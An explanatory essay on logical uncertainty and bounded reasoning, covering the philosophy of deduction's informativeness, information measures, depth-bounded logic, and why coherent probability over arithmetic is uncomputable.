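# Logical uncertainty in bounded reasoners, and whether longer derivations make AI reasoning unreliable

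## What is logical uncertainty, and why do limited reasoners have it?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from statements one already accepts, or about what a known computation will output. For example, the philosopher A. J. Ayer (1936), in *The A Priori*, thought 91 × 79 too complicated to take in at a glance. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic but has not done the multiplication will be unsure whether the product is 7189. The rules already determine the answer, so the person needs only half a minute to work it out, not any further fact about the world.

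Most writing on probability deals with empirical uncertainty rather than logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. An onlooker who knows exactly which program the computer runs may still be unsure of the output because a coin toss they didn't see determined the input. This uncertainty is empirical, and they have to look at the coin to remove it, however much they think. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, the onlooker may be unsure of the output because they haven't worked out the answer. This uncertainty is logical, and they can remove it by thinking, without any new observation. Practical problems usually involve both kinds.

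The statistician I. J. Good had recognised by 1950 that standard probability theory does not allow for doubt about logical facts. Much of the recent work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of reliable AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. They argued that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, that no satisfactory theory of it existed, and that builders of highly reliable artificial reasoners would need a better one.

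### Derivations and bounded reasoners

A formal system consists of a language with exact rules for which strings of symbols count as sentences, a list of starting sentences called axioms, and rules for writing new sentences from earlier ones. Peano arithmetic, the usual system for the whole numbers, has axioms about zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A derivation is a sequence of steps from premises to a conclusion, each of which follows a rule. When the only premises are the axioms, the derivation is a proof and its conclusion is a theorem. The sentence "91 × 79 = 7189" is a theorem of Peano arithmetic even if no one has written out its proof.

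Derivation length is the number of steps in a derivation, and it depends heavily on the rules and starting points allowed. A person who is good at mental arithmetic can work out 91 × 79 in three steps: 91 × 79 is 91 less than 91 × 80; 91 × 80 is 7,280; and 7,280 less 91 is 7,189. Someone who works it out directly from the axioms of Peano arithmetic has to add 91 seventy-nine times, and each addition means counting on by one 91 times, so they apply the rule for addition 7,189 times. A claim that long derivations take a lot of computation or are likely to contain errors therefore isn't very informative unless it's clear what counts as a step.

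Every real reasoner is bounded, meaning that it has limited time, memory or accuracy. An idealised reasoner that is logically omniscient, by contrast, knows every logical consequence of what it believes. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that the usual picture of a Bayesian, who holds probabilities and revises them by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in, includes logical omniscience. They also describe how a real agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact initial state of its universe, but be able to work out only very roughly what happens next. It would have no empirical uncertainty about which universe it was in, but would still be ignorant of most of what happens there.

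Logical uncertainty also affects ordinary empirical reasoning. To judge how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis, we have to know how probable the hypothesis makes that observation. As Bloom and Demski note in *Logical Uncertainty*, that probability depends on what the hypothesis implies. A meteorologist with a new climate model and a century of temperature records cannot say whether the records favour the model until someone has run it.

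### The cost of working things out

Computer scientists classify computations by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. A computation runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. School multiplication does, since multiplying two two-digit numbers takes four single-digit products and multiplying two hundred-digit numbers takes ten thousand, which a computer can do almost instantly. By contrast, a method whose steps double with every extra symbol takes about 10^30 steps on an input of a hundred symbols. By convention, "efficient" means polynomial-time. The convention is crude, since the hundredth power of the input size is also a polynomial, but it usually distinguishes computations that are feasible in practice from those that aren't.

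Checking a proof takes less computation than finding one. The checker confirms that each line is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier lines, so a proof twice as long takes roughly twice as much checking, or a little more. Finding the proof is harder because the rules determine which steps are legal but not which of them lead to the conclusion. Suppose a proof is twenty steps long and a searcher has ten legal moves at every point. The checker examines twenty steps, but a searcher who tries every sequence of twenty moves may have to go through 10^20 of them, which would take more than three thousand years at a billion sequences a second.

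A good idea can eliminate almost all of the possibilities a mathematician has to search. But whether some method could always find reasonably short proofs in polynomial time is a form of the P versus NP problem, and most computer scientists expect that none can. For a system like Peano arithmetic, no program, however clever, can take an arbitrary sentence and calculate a limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. A short statement may have only enormous proofs, so someone who has found no proof yet does not know how much longer to search.

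Some computations are infeasible even though they require no search. Known algorithms can in principle compute any digit of pi, but they take at least roughly *n* steps to reach the *n*th digit. For the 10^100th digit, that is far more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yuan (2016) uses this digit as his example in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* because nobody has the computing resources to determine it.

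Sometimes a reasoner could work out the answer but has good reason not to. In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking discussed a problem that the statistician Leonard Savage had raised about a person who must bet money on a remote digit of pi. To follow the standard theory of personal probability fully, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox. If it can, it is sometimes reasonable to remain logically uncertain.

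### Undone computations, possible slips and undecidable statements

People use phrases like "unsure about a mathematical fact" for three situations that have different causes and different remedies.

In the simplest kind of logical uncertainty, the reasoner has not yet done the computation that would settle the question. The 87,653rd and 10^100th digits of pi are both examples, although a laptop can compute the first almost instantly and no machine will ever compute the second. More computation would remove this uncertainty, so a reasoner with unlimited time would not have it.

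A different doubt arises once the work is finished. Someone who multiplies 91 by 79 on paper and gets 7189 may have dropped a carry. Ayer observed that people calculate more or less mechanically, so they easily make a slip and contradict themselves without noticing. This doubt is partly empirical, because it concerns whether a particular brain, pencil or chip worked properly on a particular occasion. Relevant evidence includes how often this person gets such sums wrong, how tired they were, and whether a second attempt gives the same figure. Extra computing helps only if it goes into repeating or checking the work. The formal theories of logical uncertainty mostly leave out such slips. For example, the reasoner that Garrabrant and colleagues describe receives a slow stream of theorems, all of which really are theorems.

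A reasoner can also be uncertain about statements that the axioms do not settle. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, with axioms that a program could list, has sentences that it can neither prove nor refute. Demski and Garrabrant stress that adding axioms does not fix this, as long as the axioms remain consistent and a program can still list them all. The standard example for Peano arithmetic is the sentence stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Even a reasoner who knew every theorem of the system would find neither this sentence nor its negation among them. Yuan describes the remaining uncertainty as uncertainty about models. Many different number-like structures satisfy the axioms, and the reasoner is unsure which of them is the true series of whole numbers. Further deduction from the same axioms cannot resolve this, so the reasoner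 needs some reason to accept a new axiom.

Digits of pi are never undecidable in this way. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) relies on the fact that Peano arithmetic can prove the output of any computation that eventually stops. So a proof of the 10^100th digit exists, and the only obstacle is its length. A theory of probability that allows doubt about undecidable sentences but gives every theorem probability 1 therefore cannot represent a reasoner's uncertainty about that digit.

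Reasoners often find this distinction hard to apply to their own uncertainty. When a mathematician has failed for years to prove a conjecture, it may have a proof that nobody has found, or it may have neither a proof nor a refutation. Failure alone does not show which, because no program can compute an upper bound on the length of the shortest proof for every theorem.

### Belief as a betting price

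A probability here is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that a statement is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Nothing about the statement has to be random. The 10^100th digit of pi is fixed, but most people who think about it will give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* recommends the same probability for a reasoner who has observed, but not proved, that the digits of pi tend to come up equally often.

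*On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts how Frank Ramsey, in an essay written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931, and Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, used bets to define degrees of belief precisely. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if 91 × 79 is 7189 and nothing otherwise. A person's degree of belief that the product is 7189 is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 0.5.

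The fair price can change a lot before anyone does the multiplication or observes anything new about the world. The product must lie between 90 × 79, which is 7110, and 91 × 80, which is 7280. That leaves 169 whole numbers, and a person with no reason to favour any of them would pay a little over half a cent for the ticket. Next they notice that 1 × 9 is 9, so the product has to end in 9. Only 17 candidates remain, and the ticket is worth about 6 cents. Then they check remainders after division by 9, a method called casting out nines. Dividing 91 by 9 leaves 1, and dividing 79 by 9 leaves 7, so the product must leave 1 × 7, which is 7. Only two of the 17 candidates pass, 7189 and 7279, so the price rises to 50 cents.

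The person chose to divide belief equally among the surviving candidates. Someone else might have noticed that 7279 is only one less than 91 × 80 and ruled it out at once. But some prices expose a person to a guaranteed loss. Suppose the person values the ticket on 7189 at 50 cents and a second ticket, which pays $1 if the product is anything else, at 60 cents. A bookmaker sells the person both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays, so the person loses 10 cents whatever the product is. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book. By Ramsey and de Finetti's theorem, a person's prices rule out every Dutch book if and only if they obey the ordinary axioms of probability.

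A bookmaker who has already done the multiplication needs only the ticket on 7189, which costs 50 cents and pays a dollar. The bookmaker's profit is just as certain as in the other case, but the person could have foreseen it only by finishing the derivation, and it is debatable whether such a loss reveals any fault in the person's prices. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no bettor whose strategy runs in polynomial time can exploit the reasoner's prices without limit.

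It is also strange that the person would pay 50 cents for a ticket on 7279. The statement that 91 × 79 is 7279 is false, and a false statement of arithmetic, taken together with the axioms, implies everything. Bloom and Demski apply this to bets. If 91 × 79 were 7279, it would follow that the ticket holder wins a billion dollars, so someone who gave the statement a probability of one half and accepted every implication should pay up to $500 million for the ticket. Nobody reasons like this, because nobody has traced the implications that far. A reasoner can partially believe a false statement of arithmetic only until they finish the derivation that refutes it, so a theory of such beliefs has to account for which derivations the reasoner has carried out.

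Even after the person has done the multiplication and got 7189, the ticket is worth slightly less than a dollar to them, because they may have made a mistake. If they get one in fifty such multiplications wrong, a first estimate of the ticket's value is 98 cents. The estimate would be much harder to make for a proof of ten thousand lines. For any derivation, a bounded reasoner therefore has to decide how strongly to believe the conclusion before finishing, and how far to trust it afterwards.

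## Can a logical truth tell an unlimited mind anything?

Several philosophers of the early twentieth century thought that logical truths convey no information, and that people need logic and mathematics only because their minds are limited. The idea goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), in which he called logical truths tautologies. "It is raining or it is not raining" is true whatever the weather, so nobody learns anything about the weather by hearing it. Wittgenstein thought every logical truth was empty in this way, and that in a suitable notation we could recognise one just by looking at it.

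### Hahn and Ayer

The mathematician Hans Hahn belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who drew heavily on the *Tractatus*. His 1933 essay on logic and mathematics appears in English in *Logical Positivism* (1959), an anthology edited by Ayer. Hahn considers someone who asserts that an object is either red or blue, and also that it is not red. By the rules for using "or" and "not", this person has implicitly asserted that the object is blue. If they refuse to draw that conclusion, they are breaking the rules of the language, like a chess player who moves a bishop straight up the board, and not disagreeing with anyone about the object.

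Hahn thought mathematics worked the same way, although he admitted that the proof was not yet complete in every detail. To calculate 24 × 31, we replace one expression with another that means the same, and repeat this until we reach 744. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had objected that mathematics could not possibly be one huge tautology, and the idea is hard to believe when theorems take so much work and so often surprise us. Hahn replied that we are surprised because we don't see at once everything our assertions contain, and he wrote that "an omniscient being has no need for logic and mathematics."

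On this view, deduction can direct people to new observations but can't replace them. Urbain Le Verrier calculated from Newton's law of gravitation that an unknown planet must be visible at a certain place in the sky. For Hahn, the calculation only made people aware of what they had already asserted by asserting the law, and they had to look through a telescope to find out that Neptune existed. Astronomers also used Newton's law to predict the position of Mercury, but they found the planet slightly out of place. Physicists eventually replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's.

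Hahn's omniscient being has two powers. It knows all the facts, so it never has to say that a dress was "red or blue" instead of "red". It also sees every consequence of what it asserts. Only the second power makes deduction unnecessary. A being with only that power would be logically omniscient, but it would still have to observe dresses and planets to learn facts about them.

Ayer discussed a being of this narrower kind in chapter 4 of *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). *Ayer's linguistic theory of the a priori* (Speaks, 2007) explains why Ayer needed such a being. As an empiricist, Ayer held that all knowledge of the world comes from observation, yet no observation would ever persuade us that two fives are not ten. He concluded that the truths of mathematics are analytic, meaning that their validity depends only on the definitions of their symbols. He then had to explain how anyone could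 find them surprising. He answered that a being with an infinitely powerful intellect "would take no interest in logic and mathematics", because it would see at a glance everything that its definitions implied.

The appeal to definitions is the more disputable part of this argument. As Speaks notes, people could have chosen different rules for their symbols, but the truths of arithmetic could not have been different, so a theorem can't simply be a statement about the rules. Ayer later replied that a theorem depends on the rules for its validity but does not describe them. His claim about the infinitely powerful intellect does not depend on which side is right. Someone who thinks numbers exist independently of language can still accept that a being who saw all the consequences of its beliefs at a glance would learn nothing from a proof.

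In the same chapter, Ayer claimed that the risk of error in reasoning is proportionate to the length and complexity of the calculation. This claim is about limited minds and doesn't follow from the emptiness of logical truths. A tired child may be much more likely than an accountant to make a mistake when working through the same tautology. How fast the risk grows with length depends on how often the reasoner makes a mistake at each step and how many of those mistakes they catch.

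### Measuring information by the possibilities a sentence excludes

In 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap turned the idea that logical truths are empty into a numerical theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives their two measures. Both start from a list of possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be, and a probability p(s) that the sentence s is true. In the simplest version every world is equally probable, so p(s) is the fraction of worlds in which s is true. The measures are

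cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ p(s)

The first measure is the share of worlds that the sentence excludes. The second is the information in bits, where one bit halves the possibilities. Suppose the only open questions are whether it is raining and whether it is windy, which leaves four worlds.

| Sentence | Worlds in which it is true | p | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining or not raining | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
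| It is raining or windy | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| It is raining | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| It is raining and windy | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| It is raining and not raining | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

Bar-Hillel and Carnap wanted two measures because each adds up under different conditions. Rain and wind are independent here, so the inf scores for "it is raining" and "it is windy" add up to the score for both together, 1 + 1 = 2. The cont scores do not, because both sentences exclude the dry, calm world, and adding 0.5 to 0.5 counts that world twice.

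A tautology excludes no worlds, so it scores zero on both measures. A valid deduction adds nothing either, because the premises already exclude every world the conclusion excludes. Someone who knows that it is raining or windy, and that it is not raining, has excluded every world except the dry and windy one, which is 2 bits of information. The conclusion that it is windy carries only 1 bit, which the premises already include.

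The same definitions give a contradiction the highest possible score, because it excludes every world. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this. They did not require information to be true, and they wrote that a contradiction is "too informative to be true". The philosopher Luciano Floridi later proposed counting only true statements as information. This removes the problem with contradictions, but logical truths still score zero.

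These scores differ greatly from what a person learns by calculating. If no possible world breaks the rules of arithmetic, "91 × 79 = 7189" scores zero and "91 × 79 = 7279" scores infinity. But a person who starts with 169 equally credible candidates for the product and ends with one has gained log₂ 169, or about 7.4, bits of information. Bar-Hillel and Carnap recognized another sense of "amount of information", which they called psychological, in which a logical truth might carry a good deal of information for some people, but they did not offer a theory of it.

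### The scandal of deduction

Jaakko Hintikka thought that this left the main question unanswered. C. D. Broad had called the unsolved problems about induction a scandal of philosophy, and in 1973 Hintikka argued that there was also a scandal of deduction. He wrote that any clever first-year student, told that deduction is tautological, will ask in what sense it gives us new information, since logic and mathematics would be pointless if it gave us none. *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D’Agostino and Floridi, 2008) quotes a similar complaint by Michael Dummett. If recognising the premises as true already amounted to recognising the conclusion as true, anyone who accepted the axioms of a mathematical theory would know all its theorems.

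Carl Hempel gave the standard answer in 1945, that a theorem can be psychologically new to us although it contains nothing objectively new. Wittgenstein's remark about notation suggests a less psychological reply. For statements built from "and", "or", "not" and "if", we can write out a truth table, which lists every combination of truth and falsehood for the basic statements, and check that the conclusion is true in every row where all the premises are. On this reply, a conclusion seems new only because ordinary sentences abbreviate the table.

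The table for rain and wind has four rows, but an argument with a hundred basic statements needs 2^100, about 10^30. In first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some" and can describe relations between individuals, no procedure can determine for every sentence whether it is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its non-logical words. The Bar-Hillel and Carnap score of a first-order sentence may therefore be impossible to compute. Hintikka called such measures "well-nigh absurd", because one purpose of a concept of information is to let us review what we know.

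He therefore distinguished two kinds of information. Depth information, which Bar-Hillel and Carnap's theory measures, is not computable, and deduction never increases it. Deduction can increase surface information, which is computable. Roughly, a reasoner at first gives some weight to every description of the world that contains no obvious inconsistency. As the reasoner considers more individuals and their relations, some descriptions turn out to be inconsistent, and the reasoner moves their weight to the others.

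According to Hintikka, surface information grows through steps that bring new individuals into the argument. For example, "everyone has a parent" implies that everyone has a grandparent, because any person has a parent, and that parent also has a parent. The premise relates only two people at a time, but the argument has to bring in a third.

Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson criticised this proposal in 2008, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it technically heroic but ultimately unsuccessful. One serious difficulty is that it applies only to some arguments about relations, such as parenthood. It doesn't cover arguments that use only simple properties, such as being red, or those that use only "and", "or", "not" and "if". Hintikka regarded the last group as truly uninformative because a mechanical procedure can check them. But a bounded reasoner can't finish a procedure that takes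 10^30 steps, so it would learn something from being told the result.

### Temporary assumptions and logical depth

D'Agostino and Floridi moved the boundary from what is computable to what is feasible. Stephen Cook had shown in 1971 that recognising tautologies is at least as hard as many problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. So even in logic without "every" and "some", there is probably no practical way to check in general whether the premises already contain the information in the conclusion. D'Agostino and Floridi asked which inferences a reasoner can always check quickly, and what it has to add to get the rest.

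Consider a missing parcel:

- The parcel is at the depot or with the courier.
- If it is at the depot, it is in Leeds.
- If it is with the courier, it is in Leeds.

The parcel is obviously in Leeds, but the simplest rules don't let us derive this. To use the first premise directly, we would have to know that one of the two alternatives is false. To use either of the other premises, we would have to know where the parcel is, or that it is not in Leeds. We know none of these things, so we make a temporary assumption. Suppose the parcel is at the depot. Then it is in Leeds. Now suppose it isn't at the depot. Then it is with the courier, so it is in Leeds. The conclusion holds either way, so we can drop the assumption.

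D'Agostino and Floridi call such an assumption virtual information, because the premises do not contain it. An inference has depth 0 if it needs none. The parcel inference has depth 1. At depth 2 the reasoner makes a second assumption while the first is still in force, and so on. No tautology has depth 0, not even "P or not P", because a derivation without premises cannot begin until the reasoner assumes something.

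Each extra level requires more computation. For an argument of n symbols, the time needed to check for a derivation of depth k grows at most as fast as n^(2k+2), which is n² at depth 0, n⁴ at depth 1 and n⁶ at depth 2. With n = 100, and ignoring constant factors, these bounds are ten thousand, a hundred million and a trillion steps. Every fixed depth is feasible by the convention that polynomial-time problems are feasible, but capturing all of ordinary logic takes the whole infinite series of levels.

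An inference's logical depth depends on its use of temporary assumptions, not on its number of steps. D'Agostino and Floridi give an example that goes from seven premises to a conclusion in eleven steps without temporary assumptions, so its depth is 0. A chain of a million statements, each implying the next, would also have depth 0. The parcel inference is much shorter than either but has depth 1.

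Multiplication is a problem for their claim that depth-0 inferences are the truly uninformative ones, because it needs no temporary assumptions. If we express the rules for multiplying binary numbers in "and", "or" and "not", and state the digits of 91 and 79, the digits of the product follow one after another at depth 0. So by this measure, as by Bar-Hillel and Carnap's, the person who works out 7189 learns nothing. Factoring a large number, by contrast, seems to require guessing and backtracking. The hierarchy therefore captures one important reason why deductions are hard, the need to explore suppositions, but not the labour of carrying out many easy steps.

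Another approach still treats information as excluding possibilities, but adds impossible worlds to the list. If there is an impossible world in which 91 × 79 is 7279, the true equation excludes it and is therefore informative. Hintikka defended a version of this in 1975. It is hard to decide which impossible worlds to include. If we include all of them, even the step from "it is raining and windy" to "it is windy" becomes informative, and if we include only those that respect every rule of logic, theorems are uninformative again. The usual compromise is to admit worlds whose inconsistencies are not obvious, but what is obvious differs from one reasoner to another.

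### How powerful would an unlimited mind have to be?

Hahn and Ayer wrote as if it were clear what an unlimited mind could do. An ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could find the 10^100th digit of pi or complete a truth table with 2^100 rows. But in 1936, the year Ayer's book appeared, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no program can determine, for every first-order formula, whether it is valid.

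A computer can search for a proof of a sentence by going through all possible derivations in order of length. If the sentence is valid, the computer will eventually find a proof, as Kurt Gödel showed. If the sentence is not valid, the search never ends. Even a computer that is a billion times faster will have examined only finitely many derivations at any moment.

A being that could complete an infinite search and see the result could decide validity. It would have the same power as what computer scientists call a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop. To find out whether a sentence is valid, the being would ask whether a program that searches for a proof of it will stop. It could find out in the same way whether a sentence is a theorem of Peano arithmetic. It could even settle the standard undecidable example, whether Peano arithmetic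 is consistent, by asking whether a program that searches for a contradiction in it will stop.

Even this power would not settle every question about whole numbers. It would settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because a program can check the even numbers one at a time and stop if it finds an exception. The twin prime conjecture states that however far we count, there is always a later pair of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. To refute it by direct search, the being would have to find a number with no such pair after it, and checking a single number in this way can take an infinite search. The being would therefore have to complete an infinite search in which every step was itself an infinite search. The conjecture may have an ordinary proof, but we can't count on one for every such sentence. Other sentences of arithmetic alternate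 "every" and "some" more times and need more layers of search. To know every truth of arithmetic by this method, the being would have to complete infinite searches nested to any finite depth.

Ayer's phrase "everything that his definitions implied" therefore has at least two meanings. If the definitions are the axioms of Peano arithmetic, his infinitely powerful intellect sees all the theorems, and a halting oracle would be enough for that. The intellect could still be unsure about sentences the axioms leave undecided. If the definitions somehow fix the true series of whole numbers, they imply every arithmetical truth, and the intellect needs the stronger power. In either case it would have to do something no computer could do, however fast.

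### Sending messages to a receiver who can deduce

Recent work in communication theory measures the value of deduction in a different way. In 1948 Claude Shannon calculated the smallest average number of bits needed to transmit messages from a given source, deliberately ignoring what the messages mean. Lastras, Trager and colleagues asked how this limit changes if the receiver can reason, in *Breaking through the classical Shannon entropy limit* (2025). They adopted Bar-Hillel and Carnap's principle that a statement conveys no information to someone who can deduce it from what they already know. Lastras, Lenchner and colleagues developed the model further in *New fundamental limits incorporating logical reasoning into Shannon’s information theory* (2026).

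In the model, a sender called Alice knows more about the world than a receiver called Bob. She wants Bob to be able to prove a certain statement, which follows from what she knows. She doesn't have to send that statement word for word, because any message from which Bob can deduce it will do. Let *a* be the fraction of possible worlds that Alice's knowledge leaves open, and let *b* be the fraction that Bob's knowledge leaves open but the target statement excludes. The minimum average number of bits, divided by the number of possible worlds, is

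Λ(a, b) = a log₂((a + b)/a) + b log₂((a + b)/b)

Suppose there are ten yes-or-no facts about the world, which makes 1,024 possible worlds. Bob knows nothing, Alice's knowledge leaves 15% of the worlds open, and the target statement is true in half of them. The formula, with *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.5, shows that Alice needs roughly 520 bits. Sending everything she knows would take about 625 bits, and sending exactly the target statement would take about 1,024.

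Alice saves bits because her message only has to be true in every world that her knowledge leaves open and false in every world that the target excludes. In the remaining 35% of worlds it can be either. She and Bob can agree in advance on a fairly short list of statements, and she sends the position of one that fits. That statement usually excludes more worlds than the target does, so Bob can often prove more than he needed to, even though Alice sent less. Lastras and colleagues also found that when Bob must be able to prove everything Alice can, the limit is the same whether or not she knows what he already knows.

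The formula becomes exact only as the number of worlds grows, and the proof that no method can do better assumes the worlds left open are scattered at random. The theory also covers only finite sets of worlds, so it avoids undecidable cases. In experiments, the researchers' practical methods used several times fewer bits than conventional compression of the same sentences.

*Semantic Channel Theory* (2026) proves that a receiver's reasoning can't raise the capacity of a channel above Shannon's limit, although it can reduce the number of messages the receiver has to tell apart. This agrees with Hahn, since Bob's conclusions were all implicit in what he knew and received. *Analysis of Semantic Communication for Logic-based Hypothesis Deduction* (2025) uses Bar-Hillel and Carnap's cont measure to choose which observations to transmit when bandwidth is limited.

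However, the model that Lastras and colleagues use ignores the computation that Bob's reasoning takes. Once he has the message, he can prove whatever follows from it, so within his finite set of worlds he is the unlimited mind that Ayer imagined. A real receiver might prefer a longer message that included the proof. If Alice sent a bounded reasoner the axioms of arithmetic and left it to find a proof of Fermat's last theorem, the message would be short but nearly useless.

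### What the view leaves open

Hahn and Ayer were right that an unlimited mind would learn nothing from a derivation, if "unlimited" means able to see every consequence. But their argument is about the content of statements, and a limited reasoner needs to know how strongly to believe them. Someone who has narrowed 91 × 79 down to 7189 and 7279 isn't helped by hearing that the correct equation is empty and the other is contradictory, because they don't know which is which. They also can't copy the betting prices of Ayer's infinitely powerful intellect, because they would have to do the multiplication to find out what those prices are.

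The depth-bounded logics describe more realistically what a reasoner can be expected to have worked out, but they don't supply degrees of belief either. Before anyone makes the temporary assumption about the parcel, "the parcel is in Leeds" has no truth value in the reasoner's depth-0 state of information. Someone who had to bet on a harder conclusion without time to explore the assumptions it depends on would still need a degree of belief to set a price for the bet.

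## Why does standard probability theory require certainty about every theorem?

Probability theory is the standard way to assign degrees of belief, but it allows no doubt about a statement that follows from the axioms. The trouble comes from a simple rule: if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. B can be true together with A or without it, so

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A)

In standard probability theory, a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If A implies B, then A is never true without B, so P(A and B) = P(A). P(B) is the sum of P(A and B) and P(B and not A), and the second term can't be negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B). Now let A be 1 + 1 = 2, which everyone gives probability 1, and let B be any theorem of arithmetic. B follows from the axioms, so it still follows if we add A as a premise, and B must have probability 1 too. Garrabrant and colleagues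 point out in *Logical Induction* that if the 87,653rd digit of pi is in fact a 7, a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The argument applies to every theorem, however long its proof, so even a theorem whose shortest proof would not fit in the observable universe gets probability 1.

Savage's bet on a remote digit of pi shows how odd this requirement is. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if the 10^100th digit is a 7. Most people would pay about $1 for it. The theory allows only two prices, $0 and $10, and doesn't help the buyer choose between them. Hacking stressed that the difficulty is entirely general, because the theory requires people to act on the logical implications of everything they know. An engineer who knows the load on a bridge and the strength of every beam would have to bet as if she had already done the structural calculations.

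Some philosophers accept this as an ideal that nobody attains. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, likewise treated probability as the logic of degrees of belief rather than a description of how people think, but he proposed a weaker standard for limited reasoners. The ideal is of little use to Savage's gambler, who has to name a price for a bet without computing the digit it depends on.

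The evidence that people fall short of the ideal is indirect. "Credence", the philosophers' word for degree of belief, is a theoretical term, so nobody directly observes a credence below 1 in a theorem. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* lists what we do observe. People say they are more confident that the 12th digit of pi is above 3 than that it is below 3. They complain about getting the wrong change when they have miscounted it, and they make stupid moves at chess. A theory that keeps logical omniscience still has to explain this behaviour.

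### Coherent distributions

A coherent distribution gives every sentence of a formal language a probability from 0 to 1 and satisfies two conditions:

- Every theorem has probability 1.
- If the axioms prove that two sentences are not both true, the probability that at least one is true is the sum of their probabilities.

The other familiar rules follow from these. For example, a sentence and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1.

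In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman showed that every coherent distribution divides a total weight of 1 among the complete extensions of Peano arithmetic. A complete extension adds axioms until every sentence is settled one way or the other, without introducing a contradiction, and there are infinitely many of them. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the extensions in which it holds. For example, someone might put 0.99 of the weight on extensions in which Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0.01 on the rest. But every extension contains every theorem, so all theorems get probability 1 however the weight is divided. Coherence therefore allows uncertainty only about undecidable sentences. In their paper on inductive coherence, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a coherent distribution as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach by thinking forever.

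### Why no program can compute one

No program can compute a coherent distribution for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic, even approximately. Suppose a program could take any sentence and return a number within 0.4 of its coherent probability. Theorems would score at least 0.6, and refutable sentences, whose negations are theorems, would score at most 0.4. We could then build a program S that accepts every sentence scoring above 0.5 and rejects the rest. S would always stop, accept all the theorems and reject all the refutable sentences. Its output on undecidable sentences would not matter.

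To show that S can't exist, we write another program, D, that does the following:

1. D writes out the sentence "D outputs 0". (A standard programming trick lets a program contain a complete description of itself.)
2. D runs S on this sentence.
3. If S accepts the sentence, D outputs 1. If S rejects it, D outputs 0.

D always stops because S does, and Peano arithmetic can prove what any computation that stops will output. If S accepts the sentence, D outputs 1, so S has accepted a sentence that Peano arithmetic refutes. If S rejects it, D outputs 0, so S has rejected a theorem. Either way S fails, assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

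This affects ordinary sentences. D takes only slightly longer to run than S. So if a program prices every $1 ticket on a sentence of arithmetic, we can always find a ticket that it misprices by at least 50 cents. We can find out whether the price is too high or too low by running a computation that takes slightly longer than the one that set it. A faster computer would not help, because the argument applies to every program.

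A bounded reasoner therefore has to drop some of the requirements of coherence, and since 1950 philosophers and computer scientists have made several suggestions about which ones to drop.

### Waiting until someone knows the implication

Hacking proposed in 1967 that the rule P(A) ≤ P(B) should bind people only once they know that A implies B, and that they must give probability 1 only to the logical truths they recognise. Someone who has narrowed 91 × 79 down to 7189 and 7279 can price the tickets on both answers at 50 cents. Once they finish the multiplication, they must price the ticket on 7189 at $1 and the other at nothing. Savage's gambler can offer $1 for the ticket on the digit of pi without computing the digit.

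This matches how sensible people behave, but it leaves the prices before the proof almost unconstrained. Our multiplier could price 7189 at 1 cent and 7279 at 99 cents, since the prices still add up to a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to Hacking's proposal and to a similar one Paul Christiano published in 2014. Mathematicians usually want guidance at this stage, when they suspect two statements are connected but haven't proved it.

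In 1983 Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, looked for a repair that would keep coherence at every moment. His reason came from the history of science. Astronomers had known about the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein, in 1915, argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained the shift. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayes' theorem seems to make this argument worthless. For a theory *h* and evidence *e*,

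P(h given e) = P(h) × P(e given h) / P(e)

If everyone already knows the evidence *e*, then P(e) and P(e given h) are both 1, so conditioning on *e* doesn't change the probability of the theory *h*, and old evidence could never support a new theory.

Garber replied that Einstein became more confident because he learned that his theory implied the shift. A logically omniscient Einstein would have known this as soon as he wrote down the equations, so he would have had nothing left to learn. This example suggests that assuming omniscience misrepresents ordinary scientific reasoning, though many people had regarded it as a harmless simplification in a theory of how we learn from observation.

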